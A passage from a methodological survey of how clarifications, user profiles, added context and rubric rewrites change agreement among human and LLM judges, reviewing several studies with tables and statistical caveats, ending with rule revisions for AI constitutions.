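| Adaptive evaluation | Yes | Yes |

Only the comparison between the first two settings is a re-judging experiment, because they use the same answers. In the third setting, the models tailor their answers to the user, which can make two answers easier or harder to tell apart regardless of what the judges know.

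Six models, in three pairs, wrote the answers. For each pair and setting, three people compared the answers to 100 queries, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Each person rated at most three comparisons and was randomly assigned to a setting. Mostly different people therefore rated under each set of instructions, so memory of earlier verdicts isn't a concern. Regression to the mean isn't a concern either, because the researchers didn't select queries based on earlier disagreement between judges. Five LLM judges also compared the answers to all 1,881 queries, and no model judged a pair that included its own answers.

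### How much agreement rose

The study's measure of agreement takes the most common verdict on each query (one answer, the other, or a tie), finds the share of judges who gave it, and averages those shares. If all three judges agree, the query scores 100%. Two against one scores 67%, and three different verdicts score 33%. These are the results for identical answers:

| Models compared | People, no profile | People, profile | LLM judges, no profile | LLM judges, profile |
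|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 64.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

Agreement among people rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points, but none of the three increases was statistically significant. Agreement among LLM judges rose by 7.8 to 10.6 points, and all three increases were significant. The LLM judges were tested on many more queries, which helps to explain the difference in significance.

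These percentages are less impressive than they look, because random verdicts also score high on this measure. Three judges who picked at random among the three verdicts would score 63%. If they called a tie only one time in ten and otherwise picked a winner at random, they would score about 69%. People scored 66% to 71% without a profile.

The published agreement figures and win rates are enough to reconstruct how the human judges split on the 300 comparisons:

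| Verdicts of the three people | No profile | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 77 | 93 |
| Two against one | 170 | 175 |
| All different | 53 | 32 |

More than half of the rise comes from the last row. In a three-way split, two judges prefer different answers and the third calls a tie, so much of the change is that fewer comparisons ended with all three judges disagreeing. Any two judges gave the same verdict 45% of the time without the profile and 50% with it. Even after learning about nine things about the user, two judges still disagreed on half of the comparisons. This could be because neither answer was written for that user, which would leave judges choosing between two answers that fit about equally badly.

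The LLM judges' scores need similar caution, because the judges almost stopped calling ties once they had a profile, and judges who use fewer verdicts agree more often by chance. Five judges choosing between two answers at random would score 69%, but only 62% if they also called a tie one time in ten. Fewer ties can't explain the whole gain, though, because agreement rose by at least 6.6 points for every pair whether or not Malaviya and colleagues included ties.

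### Which model the judges preferred

The profile also changed which model the LLM judges rated better. Each cell below gives the percentages of queries won by the first and second models, and the rest were ties.

| Models compared | People, no profile | People, profile | LLM judges, no profile | LLM judges, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
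| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

People kept the same favourite in all three pairs, but the LLM judges' preferences changed. Between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the judges switched away from the model that people preferred, while people's preference barely moved. In the second pair, the judges went from a tie to favouring Llama, which people liked less. They moved into line with people only in the third pair, where they switched from Gemma to Jamba. The human figures rest on fewer than 100 queries per pair, and some of the margins are small, but they are a reason not to take the LLM judges' closer agreement as a sign that they understood the user better.

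People did reverse their preference in the third setting, favouring GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. But the models had by then seen the profile and written new answers, so the reversal may reflect how well GPT-4o adapts to a user more than how judges respond to a clarification.

A likely reason for the LLM judges' behaviour is that their instructions also changed. Without a profile, they had to choose the better response, but with one, they had to check each follow-up answer against both responses and choose the response that reflected more of the answers. This added a scoring criterion, and explicit constraints of this kind can dominate a verdict. The human judges also had to rate whether each response satisfied each of the user's answers before giving an overall preference, which may have made them read more carefully. A placebo profile, with details irrelevant to the query, would have helped to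 separate these effects from the effect of the information itself.

Some evidence suggests that the profile changed what judges paid attention to. With the profile, both people and LLM judges mentioned surface features such as style and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often when explaining their verdicts, based on GPT-4o's classification of the explanations. It is less clear whether people and LLMs drew the same conclusions from a user's details. In a separate test, people and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's standard answers were to different kinds of users. Their ratings correlated at 0.65 when the users differed in age, 0.53 for culture, and 0.28 for economic situation, with 25 queries for each.

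### When the ambiguity is known

Clarification has a much larger effect when the experimenter knows exactly what is ambiguous and settles it. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and for these, linguistics students rewrote the ambiguous sentence once for each reading.

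One pair consists of "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are not a couple". Of nine crowdworkers, five said the first sentence didn't settle whether the second was true, and four said it made the second false. The workers then judged two rewrites of the first sentence. All nine said the second sentence was false when the first read "married to each other", and seven said its truth was still unsettled when the first read "both married".

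Agreement on the ambiguous pairs, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges), rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain much of this rise, because linguists decided which pairs were ambiguous without using these workers' disagreements.

Liu and colleagues also checked the workers' verdicts against intended readings. In 89.7% of cases, the majority of workers accepted all the readings the linguists had identified and gave the expected label for each. Individual workers accepted 96.7% of these readings as possible interpretations, compared with 46.7% of distractors, which were loose paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Many workers who had disagreed about the original sentence could therefore see the other side's reading once they were shown it.

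The size of this gain doesn't carry over to chatbot answers. The researchers collected pairs in which ambiguity changes the label, so there was a lot of disagreement to remove. They also rewrote the item itself, whereas judges given a profile see the same answers as before and have to work out what the user's circumstances imply. And the same workers judged the original and rewritten versions in one sitting, so they may have realized what the experiment was about.

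The pair about John and Anna also shows how hard it is to classify what remains. Two workers concluded from "both married" that John and Anna were not a couple. Strictly speaking, this is an error, because two people who are both married may be married to each other. But "both married" is an odd way to describe a couple, and the workers may have taken the phrase as a hint. If so, the rewritten sentence still had two readings.

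### Whether clarified judges get it right

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give a formula that separates a wrong guess about the user from a mistake in judging. Let Δ be how much better the first answer really is than the second for the user who asked, and let Δ̂ be the judge's estimate of it. The user's true context is c, and the context that the judge imagines is ĉ. Then

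|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>c</sub>| + |Δ̂<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>ĉ</sub>|

The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even with the true context. The second is the difference between the judge's estimates for the true user and for the imagined user.

Suppose the cheerful answer about coffee is really 2 points worse than the cautious one for a user with high blood pressure. If Anna knew about the blood pressure, she would rate it 1 point worse. Without that information, she pictures a healthy user and rates it 1 point better. Her total error is 3 points, of which 1 comes from her judgment and 2 come from picturing the wrong user. A clarification can remove only those 2 points. The formula gives an upper limit because the two errors can also cancel out. Removing one of them with a clarification could then make the verdict worse.

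To measure the first kind of error, Pitis and colleagues created pairs of answers for which the right choice depends entirely on the context. In one example, someone asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, which is right for a student in a nutrition class. The other covers the economics of the pizza industry, which is right for a student entering a business competition. Every pair comes with two contexts that favor opposite answers, so a judge who doesn't know the context can only be right half the time.

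| Judge | No context | User's situation | Explicit criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 52% | 81% | 93% |
| People (100 samples) | – | 95% | 97% |

The middle column is the closest to telling judges what the user wanted. People given the student's situation nearly always worked out which answer was right, but GPT-4 Turbo was wrong a quarter of the time. Since people found the same kind of case easy, most of the model's remaining errors probably come from poor judgment rather than an unclear request. The model did much better when given a short statement of what the answer should contain, so part of its difficulty was working out the criterion from the situation.

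GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset, and the researchers designed it so that the right choice would be clear once the context was known. Real requests are likely to be harder. A second dataset serves as a rough control, and there a longer prompt on its own evidently did little. Its pairs came with a context but were mostly clear without one, and adding it raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy only from 85.4% to 86.0%.

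Some judges ignored the context. In one test, the instructions said the user wanted bad examples, so poor answers should score higher. Llama 3 8B Instruct still chose the conventionally better answer 87% of the time on one dataset, compared with 88% without that instruction.

### Newer LLM judges

More recent models respond strongly to a description of the user. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) had LLM judges compare solutions to 100 programming problems from the point of view of four kinds of users. The models that wrote the solutions had received the original problems with no description of the user. GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model, was 3% when the user was a beginner and 91% when the user was an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions and GPT-OSS-20B long, tutor-style explanations, so it makes sense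 that GPT-5.1 did better with the advanced developer.

Like the earlier profiles, the descriptions contained more than the user's identity. Each gave weights from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's way of working, so the criteria differed too. Six graduate students judged 24 of the original comparisons and matched the LLM judges 89% of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers had kept comparisons short and chosen ones on which at least two LLM judges agreed. The study confirms that verdicts depend on the user, but it can't show whether a description brings judges closer together because it had no condition in which judges knew nothing about the user.

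*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave LLM safety judges an explanation of the user's request and scored them by F1, which combines the share of unsafe cases a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The explanation consistently raised scores on the NovelPrompts dataset but had no significant effect on MultilingualPrompts. As a placebo control, which the profile experiment lacked, judges were also given irrelevant text. It left most of their scores almost unchanged, which suggests that the gains on NovelPrompts came from the information in the explanation.

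The exact wording can still matter. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) had LLM judges compare the same models' responses from the viewpoints of different users, then paraphrased the descriptions of those users. Five of six reversals in preference remained after the paraphrasing. In the other case, the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the responses rose from 49% to 73%. A judge whose verdict changes with the order isn't applying the description consistently, so it is worth trying a clarification in two or three wordings before drawing conclusions.

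An experimenter can show judges how people have labelled similar material instead of describing what the user wants. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) did this for responses that might reveal private information. Every pair of LLM judges agreed more when shown people's labels for another response to the same prompt, and the judges also came closer to the researchers' own carefully checked labels. But this method shows judges what other people decided rather than what the user intended, so it would pass on any mistakes those people share.

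### When more context lowers agreement

Extra information can also give judges something new to disagree about. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and asked crowdworkers to judge one recommendation from each. Different workers saw none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Three workers judged whether each recommendation was relevant to the request, and three judged how useful it was. Those judging usefulness could also see what the film seeker said next.

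The last row shows a fourth version, in which workers saw only the seeker's first request and the reply. The figures are average Cohen's kappa values.

| Earlier conversation shown | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| First request only | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Judges agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation, but they agreed least about usefulness when they saw all of it. Siro and colleagues attribute the low agreement on usefulness to conflicting evidence. For example, a seeker might mention having watched a film, then reply that they plan to watch it when the recommender suggests it. A judge who sees only the reply has no reason to doubt that the suggestion was useful, while one who has read everything has to decide which remark counts for more.

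With 40 replies, differences of about 0.1 in kappa could easily be due to chance. But workers who saw none of the earlier conversation and those who saw all of it gave the same usefulness label in only 15% of cases. Two groups choosing at random from three labels would match in about a third of cases, so seeing the full conversation must have shifted the labels in a consistent direction. Workers with less context were generally more positive, apparently because they had no grounds for marking a reply down. They agreed with one another fairly well (0.64), but partly because they were all missing the same facts.

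Agreement was highest on both questions with the first request, perhaps because it stated what the seeker wanted without other remarks to obscure it. Agreement was lower with GPT-4's summaries, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.63, and lower still with GPT-4's own statement of what the seeker wanted, at 0.51 and 0.53. But high agreement again doesn't show which labels were right. Usefulness labels based on the first request were less consistent with labels from the other versions than those based on summaries were, and Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the film seekers to compare them with.

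### Separating doubt from disagreement

A judge who lacks context may be unsure of a verdict, or confident because they have assumed something other judges haven't. Ordinary ratings don't distinguish these cases. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang asked each judge for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single rating. A wide range shows that the judge is unsure, and ranges in different places show that judges disagree.

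On a scale from 0 to 1, let judge *i*'s range run from l<sub>i</sub> to u<sub>i</sub>. Individual uncertainty about an item is the average width of the ranges:

M<sub>a</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (u<sub>i</sub> − l<sub>i</sub>)

To measure disagreement, they first calculate how much of one judge's range lies inside another's:

overlap(i, j) = max(min(u<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>j</sub>) − max(l<sub>i</sub>, l<sub>j</sub>), 0) / (u<sub>i</sub> − l<sub>i</sub>)

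Wide ranges overlap more often by luck, so they subtract the overlap expected if the other judge's range were placed at random, which is roughly its width. Disagreement is the negative of what is left:

M<sub>d</sub> = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> [overlap(i, j) − (u<sub>j</sub> − l<sub>j</sub>)]

Suppose Anna rates the toxicity of a comment at 0.1 to 0.3 and Ben rates it at 0.5 to 0.9. Their ranges are 0.2 and 0.4 wide, so their individual uncertainty is the average, 0.3. The ranges don't overlap, so Anna's agreement with Ben is 0 − 0.4 and Ben's with Anna is 0 − 0.2, which makes their disagreement 0.3. If Ben's range were 0.2 to 0.6 instead, their individual uncertainty would be the same, but their disagreement would fall to −0.075, meaning they agree slightly more than expected by chance.

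Chen and Zhang call the first quantity ambiguity, but it captures only ambiguity a judge notices. In the coffee example, Anna might confidently picture a healthy user and Ben an unhealthy one. Both would give narrow ranges, so the measure would record a disagreement even though the request was ambiguous.

They tested two interventions on 50 word pairs, rated for similarity, and 50 online comments, rated for toxicity. The first added context, which was a sentence using each word for the word pairs, and for each online comment, the comment it replied to. The second left the item unchanged and added five or six guidelines that other workers had written after discussing disputed items, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Each condition had 25 new workers, with five ratings per item.

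| Items selected | Intervention | Measure | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for individual uncertainty | Context | Individual uncertainty | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Top 10% for disagreement | Guidelines | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |

All these reductions were statistically significant. But each group contains only about five items, which the researchers picked for their high scores in the first round, so regression to the mean would have lowered the scores anyway. The other intervention provides a partial control. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce uncertainty in the first group, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement in the second. This suggests that the right kind of clarification caused some of the reduction. The evidence isn't firm, because a non-significant change in five items may still be substantial, and the reported significant reductions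 compare each intervention with the first round, not with the other intervention.

The guidelines also affected more than their intended target, significantly increasing individual uncertainty on the most disputed word pairs. One guideline said that opposites such as light and dark count as similar. Workers who read it may have started to consider relationships between words that hadn't occurred to them, without enough context to decide whether those relationships counted as similarity.

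The results for all 50 items avoid the selection problem. Context significantly reduced individual uncertainty in both tasks, but average disagreement rose by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. Neither rise was significant by the researchers' standard (for comments, p was 0.026 and the threshold was 0.01), so both may be due to chance. If the rise for comments is real, a plausible explanation is that the earlier comment made judges surer of what the writer meant, but they still disagreed about whether the comment they were judging was toxic. Adding the guidelines to every item had no significant effect on uncertainty or disagreement.

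Chen and Zhang's simulation, in which targeted treatment lowered both averages, supports targeting less strongly than it appears to. The simulation kept the first-round scores for most items and replaced only the highest scores with those from a new group of workers. Regression to the mean would therefore lower the averages even if the context and guidelines had no effect. Treating every item alike doesn't have this advantage, because it replaces the low scores too. A fair comparison would run the same procedure with replacement scores from a repeat of the control condition.

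## Making the rubric more explicit

When judges disagree about what a criterion means, knowing more about the user doesn't help. The obvious remedy is to explain the criterion in more detail, with anything from three examples to five pages of guidelines. Some of these changes have had large effects, and others have had no detectable effect.

### Five pages of guidelines

In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every document that bears on a disputed subject. Junior lawyers usually sort the documents, and a senior lawyer has the final say on what counts as relevant. This setting is useful for testing clarification because one person's intent is authoritative. A reviewer who disagrees with the senior lawyer has made an error, even if other lawyers would have agreed with the reviewer.

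Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, used this setting to ask how much disagreement comes from ambiguous instructions. Their documents came from the Legal Track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. The topic they chose had a one-sentence statement, which asked for documents about altering, destroying or keeping records, and five pages of guidelines. The senior lawyer had written the guidelines after dozens of hours of working with the participating teams. The guidelines listed kinds of relevant activity, such as non-routine editing to remove information, and gave sample sentences that would make a document relevant.

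Two high school students on an internship served as judges. They judged about 234 documents with only the topic statement and about as many others with the guidelines. Half of the documents were relevant, and most were hard cases in which a team had appealed against the original verdict. At the end, the students reviewed batches from both sets again, this time together. Webber (2012), in *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?*, gives the kappas for each stage:

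| Verdicts compared | Topic statement | Guidelines | Topic statement, joint review | Guidelines, joint review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Student 1 and official | 0.454 | 0.555 | 0.677 | 0.665 |
| Student 2 and official | 0.710 | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

The guidelines barely changed the agreement between the students. Agreement with the official verdicts rose for one student and fell for the other, and neither change was significant.

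After joint review, the students agreed with each other almost completely, as you would expect. But their kappa against the official verdicts was only about 0.67 to 0.69. That was a significant improvement for student 1, while student 2 had done about as well alone. Webber suspects that student 1 was simply drawn towards student 2's view. Because half the documents were relevant, a kappa of 0.68 means that the students still got about one document in six wrong, nearly always the same ones.

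Before the experiment, Webber calculated how many documents it needed. He wanted an 80% chance of detecting a change in kappa of 0.23 at the usual 5% significance level, and found that this took 215 documents per condition. The figure is easy to reproduce. When both labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is raw agreement, and its standard error with *n* documents is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error. If kappa rises from 0.39 to 0.62, raw agreement goes from 69.5% to 81%, and

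n = 2.8² × 4 × (0.695 × 0.305 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.23² ≈ 217

Smaller effects need far more documents. To detect a rise from 0.52 to 0.62, Webber would have needed more than 1,000 per condition.

The null result therefore doesn't rule out that the guidelines removed a third of the disagreements between the students, or added as many. By the same formula, the 95% interval for the change in their agreement runs from about −0.15 to +0.16. The students disagreed on roughly 24% of the documents under the topic statement, and a rise of 0.16 would have reduced that to 16%. The true interval is probably a little wider, because some documents came from the same email message and judges tend to treat those alike.

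The other evidence doesn't suggest that the guidelines helped either. In a pilot on a different topic, with about 80 documents per condition, both students agreed less with the official verdicts when they had the guidelines (0.439 instead of 0.557, and 0.294 instead of 0.417), though the differences weren't significant. Professional reviewers with legal training also worked from detailed guidelines in the Legal Track, and their kappa with the senior lawyer was only 0.320 across all documents. That figure isn't directly comparable with the students' because the mix of documents was different.

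Webber's two possible explanations are that people may be unable to put their idea of relevance fully into writing, or that judges may be unable to keep so many instructions in mind. He also warns that the result covers one topic, one set of guidelines and two judges. The slides call the judges Marjorie and Bryan, so they seem to have been his co-authors and may have known what the experiment was testing.

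Longer rubrics don't reliably help LLM judges. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score English learners' essays with a full rubric, a simplified one or none. Three were about as accurate with the simplified rubric as with the full one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric became more detailed.

### Rewriting only the disputed clauses

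If most of a long rubric is already clear, rewriting the clear parts gives judges more to read without resolving any disagreements. Han and Kim rewrote only the most disputed clauses. Their LLM judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with experts. The method uses no human labels, so it costs little, and Han and Kim committed to their hypotheses and tests before collecting the results.

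An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first splits the rubric into separate clauses. The three datasets had 75 clauses, including HealthBench's 34 existing criteria. Five LLM judges then apply each clause to a development set containing a fifth of the articles or conversations, answering pass, fail or not applicable and giving a short reason.

The next step ranks the clauses by how much the judges disagree. Five judges form ten pairs, and a clause's score is the share of pairs with different verdicts. If three judges pass a summary on a clause and two fail it, 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten pairs disagree. If only one judge dissents, four pairs do. The procedure selects the most disputed clauses, up to five for each quality in the rubric but never more than half of that quality's clauses.

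The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the outputs the judges disagreed on and the judges' reasons. Its instructions forbid adding new criteria. If the judges unanimously passed some outputs and unanimously failed others, the clause also includes up to two pairs of these as examples, each with one passing and one failing output.

As a placebo control, the editor did the same to an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those it had not selected. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses. The five judges then scored the remaining four fifths of the data with every version of the rubric.

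The table shows how much the judges agree with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how much their combined verdict agrees with people. Agreement with people is measured by rank correlation for SummEval and for USR, a set of chatbot replies rated for six qualities. For HealthBench it is measured by macro F1, which averages how well the judges identify criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't.

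| Rubric | SummEval, judges | SummEval, people | HealthBench, judges | HealthBench, people | USR, judges | USR, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Split into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Random clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |
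| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |

On SummEval, the gain in alpha was 0.074 over the control (95% interval 0.047 to 0.097) and 0.069 over the original rubric. These gains are similar, so rewriting on its own had little effect, and it mattered which clauses the editor rewrote.

On all three datasets, however, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote random ones. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and each interval includes zero, so they may be due to chance. Either way, they are no evidence that the extra consensus made the verdicts better.

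Han and Kim think the editor may have committed the whole panel to the wrong reading of a clause, which would explain why the judges didn't move closer to the experts. The editor could tell that a clause had several readings, but not which one the experts had used. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then settling them with a few human labels or the original instructions. *PrivacyAlign* gives some support for using human labels, since its LLM judges matched the researchers' labels better when given more labels from other people.

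On HealthBench, rewriting the disputed clauses changed alpha by −0.012, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.007. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correcting for the nine planned tests. On USR, alpha rose by 0.027, which was only 0.007 more than in the control and below the 0.05 minimum Han and Kim had set for counting a change as an effect.

The most likely reason HealthBench showed no gain is that the rewrite changed too little of the rubric. The editor changed five of the 34 criteria, and those applied to only 120 of the 799 test items, or 15%. Even if alpha had risen by 0.069 on those items, overall alpha would have risen by only about 0.01. There were also no suitable examples to attach to any of the five criteria. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well on several qualities before the rewrite, and the dataset is small. Han and Kim say that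 their design can't separate these explanations.

They also had each judge score part of the data three times with the original rubric and three times with the disputed clauses rewritten. On SummEval, the rewrite reduced the share of scores that changed across repeats from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna and from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But the share rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 6.2% to 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Since two of the judges became less consistent, greater consistency within individual judges can explain only part of the gain.

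Some of the agreement gained from rewriting a clause may come from fewer mistakes rather than from less ambiguity, as a case from Han and Kim's preliminary checks suggests. Under one HealthBench criterion, any response that asks the user for more context fails. Two judges marked the criterion as met for a response that consisted entirely of such questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the response failed and then entered the opposite verdict. The criterion spells out which answer to enter, so it has only one reasonable reading and the verdict was a mistake, although Han and Kim treat the case as an ambiguity in how a negated criterion translates into an output. Stating the criterion positively might well have prevented the mistake.

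The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the rewritten clauses may suit the way those models read. The SummEval results don't suggest that this explains the gain. Average weighted kappa rose from 0.707 to 0.757 among the three Claude judges, and from 0.578 to 0.654 among three small judges from different companies. Han and Kim also used a single editor and rewrote each clause only once, whereas people who write guidelines often revise them over several rounds. They didn't test for equivalence, so the unchanged agreement with experts doesn't prove that the rewrite had no effect on it.

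### Examples, context and separate questions

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used agreement with people as its main measure, whereas Han and Kim used it as a check on the outcome. The study edited the rubrics for LLM judges but kept existing human scores, which people had given using the original rubrics. A gain in agreement therefore means that a model ranks outputs more like people who read different instructions. It doesn't show whether people would agree more with each other if they also had the edited rubric.

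The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both fairly old by now. They scored school essays on 13 criteria across three assignments and answered yes-or-no questions about whether a model's output had followed an instruction. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

One edit used a separate call to the model for each criterion instead of one call for all of them. Another kept the separate calls and added task context and three examples that had earned high, medium and low scores. For the essays, the table's counts include only significant differences.

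| Edit | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays: separate calls instead of one | Better on 6 of 13 criteria, worse on 4 | Better on 11 of 13 |
| Essays: context and examples added | Better on 13 of 13 | Better on 2, worse on 3 |
| Instructions: separate calls instead of one | 0.167 to 0.464 | 0.166 to 0.445 |
| Instructions: examples added | 0.464 to 0.471 | 0.445 to 0.426 |

Separate calls made the most difference for instruction following. When a model answered all the questions at once, it leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, where a first impression of the output carries over to later questions. The questions' wording stayed the same, so the improvement probably has little to do with ambiguity. This suggests that some disagreement blamed on a rubric comes from how it is presented to the judge.

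Adding context and examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on every essay criterion, by 0.01 to 0.11, but lowered Llama's agreement as often as it raised it. Because this edit added both, the study can't separate their effects. For instruction following, adding examples to the separate questions made no significant difference. Those examples were less useful to a judge because they came from other tasks with other questions, whereas the essay examples answered the same assignment as the essay being judged.

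Including more examples in a rubric doesn't always improve a model's agreement with people. Huynh and colleagues cut the examples in their rubrics for an overall essay score from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one assignment and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. On the two assignments where agreement fell, the original examples came with explanations of their scores. Those explanations may have mattered more than the number of examples, although the type of rubric also differed.

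Agreement tended to be lower with complex rubrics and with strict rules for combining criteria. The evidence on complexity is weak because it comes from comparing assignments that also differ in their essays. The effect of the combining rule is easier to see. To compare GPT-4o's separate criterion scores with people's overall scores, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on one. A single low score on a minor criterion can therefore leave two essays unranked. On the first assignment, tau was 0.279 with this rule and 0.437 when GPT-4o gave an overall score. The rubrics also differed in that the overall rubric told people to ignore spelling and grammar, while the criterion-by-criterion rubric scored them.

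### Who writes the clarification

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric examples written by people, who know the rubric's purpose, with examples written by a language model, which has to infer it. The benchmark tests AI agents that search the web and write long reports, and people wrote all 2,593 of its criteria. In one version, a few brief examples in brackets follow a criterion. In another, a language model rewrote each criterion with extra qualifiers and examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each report met each criterion, and the paper used macro F1 to measure its agreement with nine experts.

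| System that wrote the reports | Criteria only | With short examples | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, while the model's elaboration lowered it by 19 to 22. A judge who guessed at random, in proportion to how often the experts gave each verdict, would score about 0.50, so the elaborated criteria left little useful agreement. Sharma and colleagues think rewriting the criteria shifted their meaning and emphasis, which is plausible, though they didn't test it separately. A drop this large suggests many of the rewritten criteria no longer measured the same thing.

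Model-written rubrics don't always cause this problem. When Han and Kim had a newer model rewrite a whole rubric in one pass and told it not to add anything, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Sharma and colleagues asked their model to expand the text, and each qualifier it added was a condition the experts had never applied.

### Changing the rule until readers agree

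If agreement is the only goal, the easiest way to reach it is to change what the rule requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they revised rules for AI behaviour. They took 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models, such as a rule that responses must respect everyone's privacy. They borrowed their method from law, where agencies and legislatures rewrite statutes that courts read in conflicting ways.

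To simulate readers who interpret a rule differently, they gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, twelve sets of instructions based on ways of reading a statute. One reader sticks to the narrow wording, for example, and another considers the rule's broad purpose. Each reader decides whether a chatbot's response complies. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

The sum runs over the verdicts "yes" and "no", and *p* is the share of readers who gave each one. D is 0 if all twelve readers agree, 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split six to six.

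The researchers picked the five rules with the most disagreement and trained a smaller model to revise them. The training rewarded revisions that reduced entropy and penalised large changes to the text. They then compared the old and new rules on 5,000 conversations not used in the revision. Because they applied both versions to the same new conversations, regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

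| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and other rights | 0.345 | Don't infringe on them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
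| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

Disagreement nearly vanished, but the revision changed what the rules require as well as making them clearer. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe and gets one. The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture. A strict reader could say the recipe fails because it never mentions torture, while a relaxed reader could say the rule doesn't apply. Both would agree that the recipe doesn't promote torture, so the revision settles such cases by prohibiting approval of torture instead of requiring opposition to it. Since few everyday conversations involve torture, almost every response now passes, and entropy doesn't correct for agreement that comes from giving nearly everything the same label.

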